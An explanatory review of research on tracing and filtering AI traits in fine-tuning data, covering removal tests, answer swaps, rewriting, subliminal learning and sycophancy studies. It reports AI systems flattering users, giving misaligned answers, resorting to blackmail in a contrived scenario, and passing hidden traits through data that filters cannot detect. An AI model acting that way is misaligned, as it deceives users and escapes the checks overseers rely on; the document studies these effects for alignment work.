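
Removal tests, like those of Kowal and colleagues, check a ranking by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining the model. Researchers also retrain after deleting the same number of examples at random, because losing any data can change a model. If the ranking is useful, the trait weakens more than after random deletion.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested whether deleting targeted examples from ordinary fine-tuning data would reduce seven behaviors. The deletions clearly reduced only refusal.

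### Seven behaviors in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data with the same mix of categories. To save compute, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model.

They chose behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the mid-trained one:

- using bold type and other formatting
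- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Validating feelings is the closest of these behaviors to sycophancy. The model answered 100 questions for each behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

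The training examples were ranked with four kinds of method. The first was influence functions with EK-FAC. The second was a probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to separate answers showing the behavior from answers showing its opposite. The third compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and ranked an example highly if its activations shifted in the same direction as those for prompts that elicit the behavior. In the fourth, the language model Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated how strongly it might encourage the behavior.

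Rosser and Lee retrained the model without the top 10% of examples, then without the top 25%. Except for refusal, the targeted deletions generally did no better than random ones. The probe seemed to succeed on ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior, so the fine-tuning had probably gone wrong. For both-sides framing, they also deleted progressively larger shares of the data using the language-model judge's ranking, and the behavior declined at the same rate as it did under random deletion.

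Deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A keyword filter would have been a more direct test because it would have removed all 50.

#### Training on coding problems alone

In another experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, but bold type and validation of feelings were less prominent than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

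The researchers then took the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned, and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing top-ranked examples therefore weakens refusal, and adding them brings it back.

Another experiment involved editing the data instead of deleting it. Stripping out the double asterisks that mark bold type did not reduce the share of answers containing bold.

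### The positive control

To check that poor rankings were not to blame, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful answers to unrelated questions. They had each method remove 6,000 examples, then retrained the model and scored 800 answers:

| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Bad-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers |
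|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can find a bad source of data when there is one. But bad examples made up half of the data in these tests, as in those by Kowal and colleagues, which made them much easier to find than 50 relevant examples among 25,000.

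EK-FAC barely beat random deletion even in the control, so its failure on the seven behaviors is weak evidence that they are diffuse. It also removed more bad-advice examples than the activation method, yet left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may matter more than others, or random variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

### Limits and objections

The fine-tuned model was a rough substitute for the finished Olmo 3. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Part of the apparent rise in a behavior after fine-tuning may therefore come from the model answering questions more reliably. When Rosser and Lee began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model. For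 some behaviors this closed the whole gap, which would leave little increase for deleting examples to reverse.

The tests could also miss modest effects. With 100 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the difference between two models has to be about 14 points to be distinguished from sampling error.

The judge's instructions may have been a poor fit for some behaviors. The judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance of the user's assumptions. Those signs are relevant to sycophancy but seem unrelated to bold type.

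In the comments on the post, one exchange established that the results apply to post-training and not to filtering pre-training data, where developers also use the technique. Another reader objected that much of Olmo's mid-training data resembles its SFT data, so a model could have learned these behaviors before the experiment began. Rosser and Lee had already repeated some of the experiments starting from a version of the model without mid-training. Removal worked somewhat better in those runs, particularly for validating feelings at the 10% level, but still less well than they had expected.

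A third reader disputed the result for bold type. The reader believed that the original experiment had edited only the coding data, although the post describes removing the markers from the training data as a whole. In the reader's quick replication, done with Claude's help, removing bold from what the reader considered the right data reduced bold in answers. The replication also found bold in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so SFT would account for a much smaller rise. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and that different test questions could explain the gap. The bold result remains uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with shared code.

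### Where removal works

Other researchers have used removal successfully on real post-training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. During preference training, the model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused.

The method compares two differences in activations. For a test prompt x, it subtracts the activations on the model's answer before preference training from those on its answer afterwards. Averaging over 150 prompts gives a direction for the behavior:

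b = mean[a(x, answer after) − a(x, answer before)]

For each preference pair, it subtracts the activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted one:

d = a(x, accepted) − a(x, rejected)

All activations come from the model before preference training. The method ranks the pairs by the cosine similarity between b and d, which is high when a pair pushes the model in the direction it actually moved.

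Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, or 8%, and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Switching the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%. The probe did better than a language-model judge and a gradient method at this size, but the other two methods did better at the smallest size. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Filtering did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Switching labels also slightly reduced mathematics scores.

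Some pairs in the data pushed harmful compliance up, and others pushed it down. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. This mix may help explain why removing 8% of the data had such a large effect. If some pairs raise harmful compliance by 100 points in total and others lower it by 70, the net rise is 30. Removing a fifth of the upward push then takes away 20 points, or two-thirds of the net rise.

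Goodfire also removed every pair with an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that wrote the data, which reduced the behavior by 84%. This is much less targeted, since it would remove over a third of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. Each ranking method also selected a different set of four models.

#### The same method applied to sycophancy

Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to rank Olmo 3's preference data, but removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs, or 23% of the data, had little effect on sycophancy. The method worked on Olmo 2, so a poor ranking is a less likely explanation for this.

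Switching the labels on a much larger scale did reduce sycophancy. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer comes from one large model and the rejected answer from one small model. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% before preference training to 35%. Training on them with all their labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. The pairs strongly affect sycophancy as a group, even though removing the most suspicious ones barely changes it.

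### Formatting, safety and praise for bad physics

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, tested several ways to control what models learn from Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3. One removed individual tokens associated with a trait instead of whole examples. Another, reward shaping, subtracted a score for the trait from the reward that the model learns to maximize.

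Both methods could reduce Llama-3.1-8B's use of bold type, emoji and tables to about the level before preference training. Filtering for one kind of formatting often reduced the others too, because some classifiers detected elaborate style in general. These results do not directly contradict Rosser and Lee's experiment on bold type, because Bhalla and colleagues removed the extra formatting that preference training adds, while Rosser and Lee tried to stop formatting from emerging during SFT.

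Training on Dolci also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), which released the data, reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. Goodfire's shorter account of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives an example in which a model trained on the corrected dataset refuses again. However, reward shaping restored refusals more consistently than filtering did across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

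Sycophancy was harder to change. Preference training made the model praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of training pairs that seemed to teach this, but even their best intervention did not reduce the praise by a statistically significant amount. They suggest that the behavior is tied to broader habits that other pairs teach.

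The model already scored high on general sycophancy tests before preference training, and the training changed its score only slightly. Strong reward shaping returned sycophancy to about its earlier level but could not push it lower, and eventually reduced accuracy on other tasks. Blank and colleagues found a sharp rise in sycophancy, possibly because their tests measured only backing down under pressure.

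Data from an earlier training stage can also undermine filtering. Bhalla and colleagues used search patterns to remove a peculiar kind of fan fiction from the preference data, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data from the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

Traits were also planted in 5% of the SFT and preference data. They included cheerfulness, conflict avoidance and mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's answers. Token filtering was less reliable than the other methods for the broad traits, which, unlike mentioning goblins, don't depend on particular words.

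### Bad advice is not equally influential

The main task in the financial-advice control was to separate bad examples from benign ones. Paulo and colleagues asked whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples, all of bad career advice, and trained 12 models for each removal experiment to average out random variation.

The full dataset produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed it. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

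The examples clearly differed in influence, but they were also highly redundant. If each had contributed an equal, independent share, removing any 20% would have lowered the misalignment rate by 9 points. Removing even the most influential 20% lowered it by only about 5. Training on a random 5% (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them.

Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by predicted influence into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

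Highly influential advice tended to be confident and obviously wrong. One answer told a paralegal who wanted to move into tech to learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. A low-influence answer recommended beginner Excel classes to an experienced analyst. But influence scores predicted the retraining results better than a judge's ratings of wrongness, confidence and similar qualities did. Paulo and colleagues did not find a convincing explanation for the differences.

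The ranking also depended on the model. For automotive advice, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One model's ranking was still somewhat useful for filtering another's data, but a model's own ranking usually worked best.

### Rewriting instead of reweighting

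Deleting an example sets its training weight to zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping the prompt and changing the answer. The main test case was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 with the most positive influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the most negative. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Replacing their answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" consistently increased abstention. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

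| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Positive-influence examples rewritten | Negative-influence examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the answers to encourage compliance had the opposite effect. Rewriting more examples generally produced a stronger effect, but deleting more examples did not.

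The influence formula suggests why rewriting can do more than deletion. In a dataset of N examples, deleting z changes the trait score by about −I(z)/N. Replacing it with a rewritten version z′ changes the score by about:

[I(z′) − I(z)] / N

Suppose 1,600 flattering answers each raise a sycophancy score by 0.001 points, and a candid answer to the same prompt would lower it by 0.01. Deleting the flattering answers lowers the score by 1.6 points. Replacing them with candid answers lowers it by 17.6 points, 16 of which come from the candid answers.

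A large effect from rewriting therefore shows that the selected prompts are good places to teach the model something different, but not that the original examples caused the trait. The comparison with random examples supports this more limited claim. Luo and colleagues found that many of the selected prompts concerned unanswerable questions, including some that had been answered anyway in the original data. Training the model to abstain on these prompts is useful, whereas training it to abstain on a random coding problem may teach it little about when to abstain.

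Rewriting also strongly affected how often the larger Olmo 2 model refused harmful requests. Rewriting the positive-influence examples to encourage compliance lowered the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.84 to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63, while deleting the positive-influence examples lowered it only to 0.83. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal improved several safety scores but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

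Luo and colleagues did not test sycophancy. They could use stock phrases for abstention and refusal, but a stock phrase can't serve as a candid reply to a poem, because the reply has to discuss that poem. They note that their approach best suits behaviors with a clear opposite, and extending it to other behaviors is still future work.

### What separates traits that can be filtered

Removal works when the remaining data, combined with what the model already knows, cannot produce the trait. The experiments differ on exactly this point:

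| Trait and data | Share removed | Effect of removal | Can the remaining data produce the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Olmo 3 SFT | 10% or 25% | Larger drop than with random removal | Training on coding alone did not increase it |
| Misalignment, half bad advice | 50% | From 18.7% to 0% with the judge | Benign data did not produce it |
| Misalignment, all bad advice | 20% | From 45% to about 40% | A random 5% was enough |
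| Both-sides framing, Olmo 3 SFT | 10% or 25% | No better than random removal | Training on coding alone produced it |
| Backing down, Olmo 3 preference data | Up to 23% | Little change | Yes, after the top-ranked pairs were gone |

Whether removal works depends less on how easy a trait is to recognize in the data than on whether the model learned it mainly from examples of that trait. Phrases that validate feelings are rare and easy to recognize, but removing the examples that contain them failed. Removing examples of refusal, which is also easy to recognize, worked because the model learned to refuse mainly from those examples.

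Removing examples can also work with preference data when some pairs teach a behavior and others teach its opposite, because removing or reversing one side can change the balance. This helps with harmful compliance, where one answer complies and the other refuses, but not with backing down in Olmo 3, where Blank and colleagues found no pairs that openly contrast giving in with standing firm.

Validating feelings and praising bad physics fit this account less well. Training on coding alone produced less validation than the full sample, so some of the validation must come from other SFT examples, but no method found a set whose removal made a clear difference. The physics cluster was small and identifiable, but interventions on it had no clear effect.

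Before running an attribution method, developers can train a model on a subset of the data with no visible examples of the trait, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the trait still appears at full strength, deleting examples from the rest of the dataset is unlikely to remove it, even if the method ranks them well.

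## Telling apart traits that are spread out, redundant or already present

A trait that persists after suspicious examples are removed may be spread out over most of the data, redundant, or already present in the model before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning on 20,000 examples raises a sycophancy score by 30 points. If the trait is spread out, each example might add 0.0015 points. If it is redundant, any 1,000 of the examples might add all 30. If it was already present, the base model (the model before fine-tuning) was already capable of flattery, and almost any training in how to be an assistant might bring it out.

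These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove a random 10% | Train on a random 10% alone | Same data, different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Score falls by about 3 points | Rises by about 3 points | Still rises |
| Redundant | Hardly changes | Rises by about 30 points | Still rises |
| Already present | Hardly changes | Rises by about 30 points, even if the 10% shows no sign of the trait | Rises only if the new base model also has the trait |

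Developers cannot distinguish a redundant trait from one that was already present by removing random examples or training on a random part of the data. To tell them apart, they need to train on data with no sign of the trait, such as the coding problems in the Olmo 3 filtering experiments, or start from a different base model. When they train on a small part of the data, they should repeat it to keep the total amount of training the same, because a short run may leave any trait weak.

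### Changing the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the base model to trace the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

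Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. Yet some biases became visible only with fine-tuning. On one test of whether beliefs distort logical judgments, both base models scored close to zero, while the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the fine-tuned OLMo −0.32. This is consistent with fine-tuning bringing out tendencies that the base model already has. But the two base models also differ in size and design, so the experiment does not show that their pre-training data is responsible.

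Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that two Gemini models given only SFT after pre-training scored much like the finished models on tests of safety, misalignment and cheating. Later stages such as reinforcement learning therefore probably didn't cause most of these behaviors. The comparison does not separate the effect of the SFT data from that of the pre-trained model.

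### Seven hypotheses about failed filters

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed seven hypotheses for why filtering SFT data often fails to remove a trait. The examples about sycophancy here are illustrations:

- **Mild examples.** Some answers show the trait too weakly for the filter to catch, such as one that calls an ordinary question fascinating. The model generalizes from these to open flattery.
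- **Subliminal learning.** Answers written by a model with the trait pass it on, even if their content has nothing to do with it.
- **Persona lock-in from pre-training.** The model learned about a "Gemini" character in pre-training, and SFT examples identify the model as that character.
- **Persona lock-in from post-training.** The model infers from the SFT data what kind of assistant would write it, and the filtered data still points to the same kind.
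- **Underspecification.** The SFT prompts do not cover the situation, for example a user who shares a bad poem, so the model falls back on habits from pre-training.
- **Bad prompts.** The choice of prompts causes the trait, however good the answers are. If users in the data are always right, even perfect answers could teach a model to agree.
- **Lock-in of the pre-training prior.** Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait.

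A trait could be spread out because its examples are mild. It would be redundant if post-training locked in a persona, and already present if the cause were underspecification or lock-in from pre-training.

### Persona selection

The two persona hypotheses draw on an idea that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out in detail. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

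This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. If the prompts ask for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because a well-meaning programmer would write them too. A filter that checks only the answers would not detect this difference.

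Marks and colleagues also cite evidence about sycophancy itself. Researchers found a feature in a model's activations that responds strongly to texts in which people are sycophantic. Adding this feature made the assistant sycophantic, which suggests that the model uses the same representation for human flatterers and for itself. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how completely the idea accounts for the behavior of AI assistants.

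Persona selection could make a trait highly redundant. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a flatterer start at 1 to 1,000, and each of 200 slightly effusive answers is weak evidence that multiplies those odds by 1.1. The probability that the Assistant is a flatterer then rises above 99.99%. Removing half of the answers lowers it only to 93%, so a filter that catches only the more effusive half would appear to have failed. Removing three-quarters of them lowers it to 11%.

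### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any answer that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially.

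The effect also occurred with other animals, trees and misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Neither language-model classifiers nor researchers reading the data reliably detected the traits, so a filter that looks for signs of a trait would remove little.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student needed to share a base model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. They also proved that if both models start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

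The reasoning is short when the student minimizes squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the starting point by a small amount Δ, and J describes how the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η moves the student by:

step = ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. Unless the two models give identical outputs, the student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the data is about. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that in such cases there is "nothing to localize" in the text.

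A teacher and student model can also be partly matched. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), an animal preference transferred in 96.8% of runs when the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with a typical change of 35 percentage points. When the two had the same starting weights but had seen their pre-training data in a different order, the preference transferred in 47.3% of runs, with a typical change of 6 percentage points.

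Subliminal learning complicates the base-model test. If a trait disappears when developers switch to another base model, the first model may already have had it, or the data may have carried it in a form that only the first model could pick up.

#### How much each example carries

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on varying amounts of data from teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals. The teacher's animal stood out from every alternative in 2 of the 16 cases after 1,000 examples and in 14 after 40,000. With little data, the student of a teacher that preferred tigers might favor lions.

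Another test kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct. More distinct examples strengthened the trait until the effect leveled off. Each example apparently carries a little of the signal, as with a spread-out trait, and beyond some number the examples become redundant.

#### Banning the visible carriers

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried to stop teachers from expressing a trait by banning the tokens that carried it. They asked a teacher that loved snails to continue a list of numbers but banned all digits, and it wrote "snail". When they banned the animal's name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

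Some bans did reduce what students learned. The broadest ban cut the measured transfer to a quarter of its earlier level, even though the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher remained 81% as different as before. The visible difference between two datasets is therefore a poor guide to how much of a trait a student will learn from them.

### The swap test on Gemini

To choose between its hypotheses, Google DeepMind used a swap test, which keeps the prompts in a training set, replaces the answers with those of another model, and retrains. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Olmo 3 does not:

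- **Negative emotion.** A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarizes documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of 800 prompts on which it doubts that the year is really 2026.
- **Blackmail.** The score is how often the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

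The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on the original Olmo answers. Both runs used the same base model and prompts, so the answers must have made the difference. The runs with Kimi and GLM fit this pattern, since the students' scores broadly followed their teachers' scores.

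For these two traits, the result is evidence against lock-in of the pre-training prior, because changing the answers was enough to remove the traits. It is also evidence against underspecification and bad prompts, because Olmo's prompts were enough to produce the traits when Gemini wrote the answers.

Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own SFT data with Olmo's prompts, but the choice of teacher for those prompts made little difference. Olmo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data, so the pre-trained model seems to contribute. Google DeepMind left open whether the rest comes from gaps in the prompts, from frustrated answers that occur only in Gemini's own SFT data, or from both.

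#### Mixing answers at random

For each prompt, the researchers next chose the Gemini or the Olmo answer at random. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers grew, as a spread-out trait would. Blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers, which is closer to how a redundant trait would behave, although its scores were noisier. Neither trait appeared to depend on a few decisive examples, which would have made the scores jump suddenly in random mixtures.

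#### Swapping and dropping chosen prompts

Finally, the researchers guessed which prompts might matter. One set contained the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and another the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. They tested the first set on date confusion and the second on blackmail, with the same pattern of results:

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
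|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Almost unchanged |

Changing the answers for 5–7% of the prompts could add or remove the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

This pattern would arise if the model handled dates as its training answers about dates do and, where there are none, followed what the rest of the data implies about the assistant. Olmo's answers to the 734 prompts would then train the model to accept a date without questioning it, overriding what the other 9,266 answers imply. Dropping the prompts would remove the Gemini answers that doubt the date but put nothing in their place, so the model would fall back on what the other Gemini answers imply. Luo and colleagues also found replacing answers more effective than deleting them when they taught models to abstain.

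Date confusion responded specifically to the prompts that mention dates. Four other sets, including 2,327 prompts where a model mentioned that it might be in a simulation, affected it no more than expected. But blackmail changed in almost every experiment. It increased when Gemini's answers were used on just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused.

Google DeepMind attributes Gemini's blackmail to a tendency to role-play, which it says transfers through the role-play answers. But if so many sets of Gemini answers can produce blackmail, the success of the role-play set is weak evidence that role-play in particular is the cause.

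### Necessary, sufficient and replaceable

Google DeepMind calls the date and role-play prompts "sufficient and necessary" for the traits. This is true when the alternative to a Gemini answer is an Olmo answer. When the alternative is no example at all, the prompts are not necessary. The experiments test three separate causal claims:

| Claim about a set of examples | Test | Result for the date prompts |
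|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the trait needs these examples | Delete them and retrain | No, the trait remained |
| Sufficient: these examples can produce the trait | Keep them and take all other answers from a source without the trait | Yes, the trait appeared |
| Replaceable: other answers to these prompts can prevent the trait | Keep the prompts, swap the answers and retrain | Yes, the trait disappeared |

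A removal test measures only whether a trait depends on particular examples, not whether those examples can produce it. The date prompts can produce date confusion almost on their own, but developers who deleted them and saw no change might conclude that they had nothing to do with it. Conversely, Kowal and colleagues produced a strong trait with a selected part of their data, but this doesn't show that the full model depended on those examples.

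In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) added a small share of conversations that reward honesty, openness to correction and similar traits to ordinary reinforcement learning data. The model improved on 44 of 53 other tests, including one for sycophancy. When the added conversations were all about health, behavior still improved in other domains. When the researchers left out conversations about health and science, answers about health still improved. Health conversations were therefore sufficient for a broad improvement but not necessary, even for improvement on health.

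Whether examples are sufficient or replaceable also depends on the rest of the data. The 734 date prompts were sufficient for a Gemini base model when the answers to all other prompts came from Olmo. If those other answers had dealt with dates more firmly, they might have canceled the effect.

### What the swaps leave undecided

The experiments do not show why the trait returns after the date prompts are removed. Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining Gemini answers may point to the same persona, or that they may contain milder versions of the behavior. Under either explanation, the trait would remain after the prompts were dropped, and random mixtures would change it gradually. Researchers could test between the two by rewriting the remaining answers to remove every mild sign of doubt while keeping Gemini's general manner. If the date confusion remained, mild examples would be a less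 likely cause.

Subliminal learning also remains possible, although Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against it because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. The students scored lower than their teachers on date confusion but higher on blackmail, so they did not simply copy them.

More recent studies weaken the argument from different parameters. Dong and colleagues found some transfer of hidden traits between model families, though it was noisier than transfer within one model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found such transfer in ordinary reasoning data. They trained one version of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every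 version of the teacher could solve. They then trained smaller models on answers from one version or the other.

In tests where a goal conflicted with human safety, a Granite student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option 52% of the time, compared with 28% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. Tang and Yen excluded from training the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. This reduced the gap between the Granite students by 64% compared with excluding random tokens, but the gap between two Qwen2.5 students by only 28%. Much of the trait was therefore in small choices of wording, but some was elsewhere. Students of a second pair of teachers, based on Mistral, showed weaker and less consistent effects.

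By contrast, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that subliminal learning occurred only when they trained a small adapter, not when they updated the whole model. They attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the student's activations, and found that such directions transfer poorly between models. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Word choice in a reasoned answer can have a meaning that any model can learn, so Tang and Yen's result is closer to the hypothesis of mild examples than the owl numbers are.

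The swap provides limited evidence because Olmo's answers differ from Gemini's in length, style and quality as well as in the trait, and any of these differences could affect the result. Google DeepMind also describes its results as preliminary. It used 10,000 Olmo prompts and has not yet swapped answers within Gemini's real SFT data, where a developer would want to find the cause.

Blackmail raises a further problem, because a model may avoid it only by failing to notice the opportunity. Olmo almost never noticed it. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other students, but was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice. A reduced ability to notice the opportunity therefore doesn't fully explain its lower score.

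### Attribution for traits that rest on many examples

Google DeepMind considers ordinary attribution best suited to traits that depend on a few examples, because this method usually estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data. Swapping lets researchers replace any share of the answers without shrinking the dataset or changing its prompts, and it usually has a larger effect than deletion.

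The argument holds for redundant traits but not for every trait, since Goodfire reduced harmful compliance by removing tens of thousands of preference pairs. Even for redundant traits, influence scores can show which examples teach the trait most strongly, as they did for the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied. Removing examples is a weak test of the scores for these traits, so researchers could instead train on the top-ranked examples alone or use the scores to choose which answers to swap.

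Each swap test takes a training run, and someone has to guess which prompts to try. Google DeepMind tried five sets of prompts, and only one affected date confusion more than expected. The influence formula for rewritten answers can help by estimating a swap's effect in advance, although the estimate may be poor when the swap is large.

None of the Gemini experiments measured sycophancy. A swap test for it would keep the prompts in which users share their work or opinions and replace the answers with those of a more candid teacher model. Such a teacher may be hard to find, because many chat models flatter users to some degree, and a student trained on their answers would probably pick up a milder form of the habit.

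## Sycophancy traced to training stages, datasets and reward signals

Developers can also look for the origin of a trait without changing any training data, by measuring the trait in copies of the model saved after each training stage. Researchers have usually suspected that sycophancy comes from preference training. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their choices could learn to agree.

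### Evidence that people prefer agreement

Perez and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2022. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gathered evidence for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

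They then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression used these features to predict which answer people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wᵢfᵢ)

Here fᵢ is +1 if answer A shows feature i more strongly, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The regression estimates a weight wᵢ for each feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to choose truthful answers.

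Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model behind Claude 2, which scores answers as a person might, to pick the highest-scoring of many answers. Choosing from more answers increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggested to them that pre-training and SFT probably contribute too.

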